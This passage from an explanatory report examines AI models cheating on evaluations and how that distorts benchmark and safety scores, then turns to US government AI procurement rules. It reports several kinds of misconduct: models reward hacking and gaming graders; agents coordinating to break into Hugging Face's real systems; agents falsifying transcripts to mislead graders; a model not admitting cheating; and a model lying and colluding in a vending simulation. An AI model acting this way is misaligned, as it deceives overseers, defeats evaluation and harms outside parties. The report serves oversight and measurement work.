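| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points, so the order of the models within each company could be due to chance. The gap between the two companies is probably real. It may be larger than measured, because AISI couldn't see all the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which left the monitor less text to check.

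These are rates of attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised a score. AISI also reviews the runs behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. It acknowledges that this statement can only cover cheating that someone noticed.

When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

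The number of cheating cases also depends on how cheating is defined. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, counts a model as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how the test works, even if it breaks no explicit rule. CAISI found that some of its own instructions had been unclear. It hadn't told models that they couldn't look up solutions to one set of challenges, or that they had to use the specified flaw in another. A model that crashed the server made the score meaningless, but it may not have broken any rule it was given.

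Researchers disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more than capability. NIST cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that could not be solved honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Impossible tasks leave cheating as the only way to pass, so both findings could be right. (The security company Gray Swan now ranks models by reward hacking.)

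### Three ways to count a run that cheated

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solving 50 honestly, passing 20 by cheating and failing 30. Its score depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 passes gained by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Count as failure | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Discard | 50 ÷ 80 | 62.5% |

A rival model that solved 55 tasks and never cheated would score higher if cheating counted as failure, but lower under either of the other rules.

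To measure ability, an evaluator needs to know the share *q* of the 20 tasks that the model could have solved honestly. The ideal score is then 50 + 20*q* percent. Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0, and counting it as success sets *q* to 1. Discarding the runs is equivalent to setting *q* to 0.625, the success rate in the remaining runs, which is probably too high if models cheat mainly when they are stuck.

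In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR normally counts cheating as failure, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on that rule.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
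|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a far wider spread than in the example with 100 tasks. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had no data on several of them after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule.

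METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it had to rely on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Anthropic has used more than one rule for scoring flagged answers. In March 2026 an improved detector found nine more answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached by unintended means on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Anthropic marked all nine as wrong, which lowered the published score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic (2026) also corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead excluded flagged runs from the final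 scores, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on that model's system card. The corrections to the two earlier models' scores were under one percentage point, but the choice of rule would matter much more for a model that cheats as often as Sol did in METR's test.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators can discard cheating when it is rare, but should consider automatically scoring it as a failure when it is common. This is sensible because the choice barely affects the score when cheating is rare. If only one of 100 runs had passed by cheating and 49 had failed, the score would be between 50% and 51% whether the cheating run was counted as a pass, discarded or counted as a failure. CAISI also recommends closing loopholes, for example by running coding tests offline.

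Two analyses of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro show that how often a model cheats can be a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. The test environment contained the correct fixes. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve, which examined a sample of runs, found that Claude Opus 4.6 used these fixes in 25% of its passes and Opus 4.7 in 18%, and found no such cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. But when Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared standard and stricter test conditions, Opus 4.6 scored less than one point lower under the stricter ones.

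Both findings could be correct if Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of those tasks without the answer, which would make *q* close to 1. The companies may also have used different settings, which could explain the difference instead. Under Cursor's stricter conditions, the newer Opus 4.8 scored 14.1 points lower and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 20.7 points lower. Cursor had no commercial reason to exaggerate its own model's drop, and it says it no longer treats that model's standard score as reliable.

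### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to satisfy a grader they had misunderstood. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack.

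OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

Most of the trouble began with impossible tasks. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents were told that any other method would fail. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and expected the grader to check how they got each flag. They aimed to use records of other test runs on Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it.

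The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version checked only the flag. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not raise their scores.

This also means that OpenAI's grader would have counted cheating as success. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). If at least 30% of the tasks (about 270) are impossible by the intended route, models must already have received credit for some 70 of them by another route. The estimate is rough and may not apply to exactly the same tasks, but a reader of any ExploitGym score should ask whether the grader checked the method as well as the flag.

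The incident also exposed a weakness in reading transcripts to check for cheating, as AISI, CAISI and Anthropic do. Agents falsified the record of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command when the computer had run another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and seemed aimed at fooling the automatic grader rather than people. But a model that did this well could make a cheating run look like an honest success, and no scoring rule would correct for it.

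The investigators had six days on site and far too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation and an unreleased research model for nearly all the rest. They couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their account of the motive is still fairly strong evidence, since many agents explained their reasons at length and OpenAI's own account also describes agents continuing the attack because of their beliefs about the grader.

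OpenAI says it is training models more with graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. The company also built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards used in its products.

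### What happens when a model recognises a safety test

A result of 0% is excellent if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Suppose instead that a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, it misbehaves only in some of the other 40%, and the measured rate is

(1 − 0.6) × 10% = 4%.

A reader who relied on the 4% figure would expect fewer than half the problems that users will see. The error grows as the model gets better at recognising tests, as this table shows for two models.

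| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate if the true rate is 10% | Measured rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 4% | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A developer could replace a model that misbehaves 10% of the time and recognises 60% of tests with one that misbehaves 20% of the time and recognises 90%. If both models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the published misbehaviour rate would fall from 4% to 2%, although the new model misbehaves twice as often in use.

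If the developer knew that the model had recognised 60% of the tests, it could correct a measured failure rate of 4% by dividing it by 0.4, the share of tests the model didn't recognise, which gives 10%. This doesn't work for a rate of zero, because zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. With no failures in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If the model recognised 60 of those runs, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 7.2%.

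Recognition can also make a safety score worse. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 behaved when running a simulated vending-machine business. It lied and colluded with competitors, and it sometimes justified its conduct by noting that nobody real would suffer. At one point it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Its testers warn against drawing too much from one evaluation, but a model like this might treat real customers better than simulated ones. The general formula therefore needs a second rate:

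measured rate = (1 − *r*) × (rate when the model takes the run for real) + *r* × (rate when it recognises a test),

where *r* is the share of tests it recognises. With 5% for the first rate, 15% for the second and *r* at 0.6, the measured rate is 11%, more than double the rate in real use.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave models fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, using a test Anthropic developed. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026)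 reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%.

These percentages depend on the scenarios. A dramatic story in which a company is about to shut down its AI is easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary coding request, so Kimi K2.6 wouldn't necessarily recognise 60% of all safety tests. The two news reports also differ on whether recognising a test changed the models' behaviour. Constantin writes that it did, while Chow writes only that it could.

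A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, says that about 24% of training episodes in some coding environments showed hidden awareness of grading. Those environments were chosen because the risk of a model gaming the grader was high, so the rate elsewhere may be much lower. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations (patterns of activity inside the network) could largely distinguish tests from real use.

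In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses had often included claims that it recognised the scenarios. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. Withholding unreliable results is better than advertising them, but it leaves readers with no measurement of the behaviour.

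Anthropic has also suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness. If a model then misbehaves more often, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. The method relies on finding the right representations, and suppressing them could change the model in other ways.

A third approach is to make tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI's method of replaying past ChatGPT conversations does this well for everyday harms, but it is less useful for rare and serious misconduct, which may hardly appear in those conversations.

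OpenAI has been open about the limits of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the system card, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The release announcement gives the 0% figure without a similar warning beside it.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

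A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. If the two rates in the formula are equal, the measured rate is correct however many tests the model recognises. Anthropic's findings on Sonnet 5 give this objection some support. The model's awareness of being tested had risen sharply, but the company found only "modest behavioral effects".

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew they were in an evaluation, but they still broke into the company's real systems. However, they thought they were being graded on hacking, and a model that believes it is being graded on safety may act differently. Many of the agents kept up the attack for days because of a check they wrongly believed existed, so the incident is better evidence that a model's beliefs about a grader can affect what it does.

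Researchers can better test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping the scenario the same and changing only whether the model recognises it. Anthropic tries to do this by suppressing internal representations. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't won't settle the question, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones that tempt the model least, or most.

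Changing the product settings is a less precise test because it alters several things at once. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and scaffold. The instructions may have made the rules clearer, or the familiar setting may have made the model act more cautiously. The rate of misconduct in a stripped-down test can therefore be much higher than in the finished product.

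METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model appeared to misbehave far less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

Developers could fairly object that this makes good news impossible, since even a low rate of misconduct is suspicious. METR answers that ordinary testing before a launch can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that evades the monitors, and that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. With that access, they could check whether a low rate in tests matches what monitors find in the model's everyday work, and whether those monitors catch misconduct that researchers have planted.

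## Benchmark scores in government purchasing

Few outsiders can get deep access to a company's systems just by asking, but a large customer can make that access a condition of a sale. Governments have mostly asked for less. US agencies must now collect documents about bias and risk when they buy a large language model, and most of those documents come from the vendor.

### Three ways a score can affect a purchase

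A buyer can make a score a condition of eligibility, for example by considering only models that get at least 90% on a test of political neutrality. The threshold matters most to a vendor just below it. A vendor whose model scores 89% could become eligible to bid by gaining one point, which it might do by rerunning the test or changing the settings. A vendor at 95% gains nothing from a higher score, so it has little reason to game the test or to improve.

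A buyer can also use the score to rank bids, and then every point is worth money to every vendor. Suppose price counts for 70 marks out of 100 and a benchmark for 30:

total = 70 × (lowest price ÷ this bid's price) + 0.3 × benchmark score.

A vendor that bids the lowest price, $10 million, and scores 80 on the benchmark gets 70 marks for price and 24 for its score, or 94 in total. A rival that scores 90 can charge about $10.45 million and still tie. The extra ten points are therefore worth about $450,000, whether they come from a better model or from publishing the best of many runs.

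Finally, the vendor can promise in the contract that the model will reach a certain standard. If the buyer retests the model after signing, a vendor that inflated its score to win the contract may fail, which discourages gaming. If the vendor does the retesting, it has a reason to keep gaming throughout the contract. Either way, the vendor will want the promise to be vague or easy to keep.

### What the US budget office requires

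In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to tell agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025).

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and forbids its developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

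Agencies must include requirements on these principles in every new solicitation or order for a large language model. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them as well. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance to its contracting officers in May.

Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, guides for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and its model, system or data cards. OMB notes that the cards often include benchmark scores, so an agency will usually receive some scores even if it doesn't ask for them.

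An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. It may also ask for benchmark scores on a model's bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". BBQ fits that last description well, but its accuracy tracks reasoning more closely than other tests of bias, so a vendor could satisfy the request with a score that mostly reflects how capable its model is.

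Agencies can use a score in all three ways under M-26-04. OMB tells them to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In a footnote, it also lets them use the vendor's disclosures to rank offers if the solicitation includes this as a factor. But OMB sets no pass mark for any test. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance doesn't prohibit agencies from buying any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information.

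The link to payment is also weak because some vendors charge the government almost nothing. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. An agency that withheld payment would cost xAI 42 cents, so the only real penalty is losing the government as a customer.

### Vendor self-evaluation and the case for light documentation

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on public purchases of AI, supports the aims of M-26-04 but thinks OMB left vendors to judge themselves. The main complaint in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) is that the AI industry writes many of the benchmarks, companies can tune their models to do well on them, and the government then relies on the scores those companies report. Hickok wants independent evaluations instead.

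The cards are another weak point, since OMB doesn't specify how much detail they must contain. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and the later card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias", according to Hickok. An agency that requested the Grok 4.1 card would have met the minimum requirement on that item without learning anything from it about political bias.

Hickok also objects that OMB gives existing contracts a "free pass", which is slightly too strong. OMB tells agencies to add the new requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. But if an agency decides that this isn't practicable, the contract can run to its end unchanged. xAI's 18-month term lasts until about March 2027.

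Enforcement has been weak. Hickok's group and others warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing the chatbot's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the administration's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but by March 2026 the administration had expanded Grok's use.

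A buyer can measure how often a model gets facts right and how often it admits that it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, the factual test from Artificial Analysis, already measures both. Hickok therefore goes too far in arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true, which would make the truth-seeking principle close to meaningless. Neutrality is much harder to measure, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like.

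One argument for light documentation is that detailed assessments take time, and purchasing staff have many other things to buy. Agencies also often get a model through a reseller or as part of a larger software product, and the seller may know little about how the developer trained it. OMB recognises this and tells agencies to adjust their requests accordingly. It also tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable. A vendor that feared losing its trade secrets might decide not to sell to the government.

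Hickok answers that rights and safety matter more than paperwork. Hickok also reports that the more than 20 public purchasing professionals interviewed for research all agreed that robust evaluations are needed and wanted them to be independent. People who agree to be interviewed about this subject may care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

Hickok has the better argument about who should do the testing, but the defenders of light documentation are right that longer documents aren't necessarily more useful. An agency could learn more from one page than from a 200-page card if the page gave the model version, the settings, the number of runs and one score from an independent tester. M-26-04 doesn't prevent this. OMB wrote it to complement an earlier memorandum, M-25-22, which Hickok says requires independent evaluation. But M-26-04 doesn't repeat that requirement, so an agency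 could easily overlook it.

### Political-neutrality scores from OpenAI and Anthropic

In the months after Trump's order, two of the largest vendors published tests of political bias. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025, and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November. Selling to the government was probably one motive, though both companies have many other customers who dislike a partisan chatbot.

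| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics, worded with different political slants | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair asking for help from opposing sides |
| What it measures | Five kinds of bias, such as presenting one side only or voicing a political opinion as the model's own | Whether the model helps both sides equally well |
| Main grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
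| Rival models | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, Llama 4 |
| Main result | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier models | Gemini 97%, Grok 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 66% |

GPT-5 looks good in one column and mediocre in the other. Both results could be right, because a model can be much less biased than its predecessor and still trail its rivals. But a federal buyer who saw only OpenAI's result could not compare GPT-5 with other companies' models.

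Anthropic's test is more useful to a buyer because it includes rivals, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a table in which two of them scored slightly higher than its own models. But Anthropic chose the definition of fairness, wrote the prompts and used its own model as the main grader. It got broadly similar results with GPT-5 as a grader, which makes simple favouritism by the grader less likely. Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it, but other developers can now train on it too.

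OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The total includes answers about subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. If 1% of answers concerned politics (a hypothetical figure), 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. An agency that planned to use the model to answer questions about immigration policy would care about the rate among political answers.

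A test based on paired prompts can also conflict with the truth-seeking principle. For example, a tester might use one prompt to request evidence that a tax cut paid for itself and the other to request evidence that it didn't. If the evidence clearly favours one side, a truthful model can't make both answers equally strong, so it may lose marks, while a model that invented good evidence for both sides might score perfectly.

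A month after Anthropic published its test, OMB gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method vendors could describe to agencies. This makes such a score more useful for selling to the government, though it doesn't show that OMB had Anthropic's test in mind. Anthropic still reports on political bias in its system cards, including the one for Fable 5.1. Agencies must request such cards, so these results now reach federal buyers as part of the standard paperwork.

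### Objectivity and speed at the Pentagon

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out more ambitious rules in January 2026. In a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them "a primary procurement criterion". He gave the same status to a vendor's ability to get its latest models into use within 30 days of their public release.

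Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. This concern is reasonable, since new models come out every few weeks and an older one may be less capable and less safe. But he also listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

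The 30-day rule leaves little time to check a vendor's claims. If a model's card came out as late as Grok 4's did, a department that met the deadline would already be using the model. Even a card that arrives on time may change within the 30 days, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

Thirty days can be enough for a tester who has prepared. SecureBio reported the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's protections in four days, but it already had its tests ready, and OpenAI gave it access before the launch. A buyer that wants both speed and scrutiny could require vendors to provide similar early access.

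The department has been slow in practice. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), officials announced on August 31, nearly eight months after the strategy came out, that Grok and ChatGPT had joined GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. (Hickok had written in March that Grok was already there.) A platform that takes so long to add a vendor will struggle to meet a 30-day target, though the delay doesn't prove that the department broke its rule, which applies to future purchases.

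Defining objectivity was likely to be harder than setting a deadline. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asked what objectivity would mean "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". There is no answer key for what a foreign general intends to do. A benchmark could test whether a model reports known facts correctly and states its uncertainty, but two competent analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

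The 90 days ran out on April 9, 2026, and it is unclear whether the office issued the benchmarks. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still listed objectivity as a primary criterion in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026).

The Pentagon also issued guidance for buying AI that month, and it relies on vendors' documents. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memorandum with templates that purchasing staff can use to choose which documents to request, tell vendors what to submit and write the two "unbiased" principles into contracts. Each part of the department must follow the principles but can adapt the wording to its own purchases. The guidance is therefore close to what OMB asked of every agency ten months earlier.

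Under this system, officials could still rank bids by vendors' own neutrality scores. Without a common benchmark, each vendor can submit the test on which its model does best. The scores would then be true but impossible to compare, as in model release announcements.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, instead wrote a standard clause for AI contracts that gives the government a right to test the model itself. GSA published a first draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

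GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to provide documents on request, including system cards or their equivalent, the methods they used to detect violations of the Unbiased AI Principles, and the model's known biases, limitations and performance figures. GSA asked for existing commercial documents, so vendors wouldn't necessarily have to run new tests.

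The draft also let the government run automated tests on the product at any time, "using its own benchmarks", and required vendors to provide the tools to do so. GSA didn't have to show vendors the questions or explain its methods.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. GSA softened several terms in June but made the promise about bias stricter. The first draft required the vendor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model followed the principles, while the June draft required the vendor to ensure that it did.

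GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies mainly objected to being held responsible for models they don't control. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, said that contractors who only operate a model generally can't guarantee its neutrality.

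Civil liberties groups wanted the principles removed for a different reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other groups called the principles ill-defined. They worried that officials could use a vague ban on ideology to punish vendors for answers the administration disliked.

GSA then dropped most of the language on bias. Will (2026) reports the final terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

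| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Ban on building in partisan judgments | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Government may run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
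| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause requires a weaker promise from the vendor but makes it easier for the government to stop using a model. This is a sensible trade because nobody can guarantee that a model will never give a biased answer, and a vendor that signed such a guarantee would be careless or expect nobody to check. The right to suspend use is also effective when the contract price is tiny, whereas charging the vendor for removal costs may not be, because the charge is capped. On an order worth $0.42, the vendor would owe at most about ten cents.

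Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). But vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, even though GSA deleted the list of principles. The government can also still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people.

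The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software with a language model as a material feature, if they handle government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that prime contractors can show compliance partly through written assurances from their subcontractors. A contractor can pass on a developer's assurance without testing anything, so this part of the clause has the same weakness as vendor-reported scores.

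Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less truthful. This could be valuable because vendors often update their models, so a score from the time of purchase soon goes out of date. An agency that switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would want to know that the newer model more often fails to report obstacles. But the vendor measures the change itself and is the first to judge whether it is "material".

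### When the buyer runs the test

A buyer's own test removes several of the easiest ways to game a score. The vendor can't choose which results to publish, and it can't train on questions it hasn't seen. GSA's March draft also specified that the government would test the system as set up for its own users. That version may have different standing instructions and filters from the version in the system card, and the instructions alone can change the safety results a great deal, as with Fable 5.1.

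But a vendor can't examine or challenge the result of a secret test. OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified only because it had access to the problems and their answers, and a secret government test could contain as many errors. Pullin and colleagues explain that the June draft required GSA to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited biased AI as its reason for acting against a vendor. This is a fair compromise because it keeps the questions private until a vendor has something to lose, though GSA may have to write new ones after revealing them.

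Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Suppose an agency asks a model 200 new questions every month and suspends it if more than 2% of the answers (five or more) are biased. A model with a true rate of 1% would still fail about 5% of the monthly tests by chance. Over a year, it would have about a 47% chance of failing at least once. The agency could avoid most of these mistakes by running a second test with new questions before suspending the model. With the same limit, the model's chance of failing both tests in a given month is about 0.3%.

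The Pentagon wants to build its own system for testing AI models. In early 2026, it and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies requested proposals for one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The "evaluation harness" would connect to different companies' models and measure them against benchmarks. It would also test models working with people, acting as agents and facing attackers, and it would keep monitoring them in a simulated environment. Such testing could reveal problems that a multiple-choice score would miss.

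Such a system needs common benchmarks and people to run it, and the Pentagon has been short of both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department lacks standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety and proposes a central hub that would test models before officials buy them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use of AI in the military had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Agencies could borrow some tests instead of writing their own. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), for instance, reports that the standards agency launched an evaluation platform in July.

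The European Union offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI that tie performance to a particular use. A group of purchasing experts updated them in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. In the full version, the parties specify the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy it must reach, and how they will measure that accuracy. The buyer can also audit the supplier. The clauses bind a supplier only if the buyer chooses to use them.

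Under the European approach, a city buying software to sort benefit claims would specify how often the software must sort them correctly, and could check a sample of real claims by hand. A US agency buying the same software could ask for general evidence that the model is truthful and neutral. The European requirement is narrower and harder to satisfy with a well-known benchmark, but the buyer must know in advance what it will use the system for. That is difficult with a general chatbot, which thousands of employees may use for tasks not listed in the contract.

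## Independent testing, safety rankings and reporting standards

A buyer can't write its own test for every task, so it has to rely partly on results from tests that others ran. It can trust them more if someone other than the developer ran the tests, if the developer hadn't seen the questions, or if the developer had to report how it got its scores. Companies, researchers and governments are trying all three approaches, and each approach creates its own incentives.

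### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 run by outsiders, or just over two per card. The same few outside testers appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from companies whose models they help to evaluate. The funding comes mainly from a small set of charities, companies and governments.

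A short multiple-choice test and a month of expert attacks can each count as one evaluation, so the 68% figure doesn't measure the share of effort. Developers also choose which outside tests to mention. The funding data cover only what testers and funders disclose, so testers may depend on developers more than the mapping shows.

The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, but this would be true of any young field with a few large donors. Whether a funder gains from a good result matters more. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and gained from a good result on it. A charity usually has no such stake, though it may prefer tests of the dangers it already worries about.

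*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main problems when companies assess their own models. Outside testing reduces this problem because outsiders have less reason to stop looking once the results are reassuring. SecureBio's discovery that GPT-6.2 Astra was missing a layer of protection shows how useful outside testing can be.

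### How access and money can shape findings

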